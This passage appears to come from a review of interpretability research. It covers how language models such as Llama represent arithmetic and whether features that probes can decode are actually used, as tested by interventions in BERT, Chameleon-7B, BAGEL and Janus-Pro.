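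Llama has circles like those in the toy models, but uses them for ordinary rather than modular addition. A small network trained to add modulo 59 has no other task, while Llama has to do ordinary addition anyway and can reuse it for calculations with months. Llama does poorly when explicitly asked to add modulo 7, 12 or 24.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests another reason toy results may not carry over. It reports that what models learn when trained from scratch on addition depends on how numbers are split into tokens. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training.

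Researchers also have not agreed on one procedure that language models use for arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews several accounts. In one, MLPs estimate the size of an answer while attention handles the modular part. In another, separate circuits compute the units, tens and hundreds. In a third, models place numbers on a helix and combine two helices to add. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described arithmetic as the combined effect of many simple heuristics, each implemented by a few neurons. Some of these accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail, as Clock and Pizza may, and others may apply only to particular models.

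### How often the inference fails

The base-conversion models are a counterexample to the general rule that a model uses whatever a probe can decode, but they don't show how often the rule fails in language models. To measure that, researchers would have to choose many quantities in advance, then probe for each one and intervene on it in the same models. Elazar and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on BERT, but they covered six grammatical properties in one early model, which is far too few to estimate a general rate.

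That rate could be higher or lower than in toy models. A language model computes far more about its input than any one answer requires, so many quantities should be decodable without affecting that answer. But it also performs many tasks with the same activations, and a quantity that has no effect on one task may be essential for another. In the base-conversion models, a quotient that didn't help to produce the digit had no other use. Anyone claiming that a language model doesn't use a quantity therefore has to specify the task.

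In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. In one of these, Chameleon-7B, they removed the direction that separates text from images and then gave the model text-only problems. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation and rose by 5.6 points on Boolean logic, so the model seems to use this direction for spatial reasoning.

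Two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. Probes could read spatial information in the understanding pathway, but Zhang and colleagues found no direction or group of directions there whose removal affected only spatial tasks. They conclude that this pathway does not control spatial reasoning. But removing its main direction damaged performance on all kinds of task, so the models may use the spatial information in a form too entangled with other information to remove separately.

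Counting published mismatches between probes and interventions would not give the rate either, because researchers are probably more likely to report a surprising mismatch than a probe that worked as expected.
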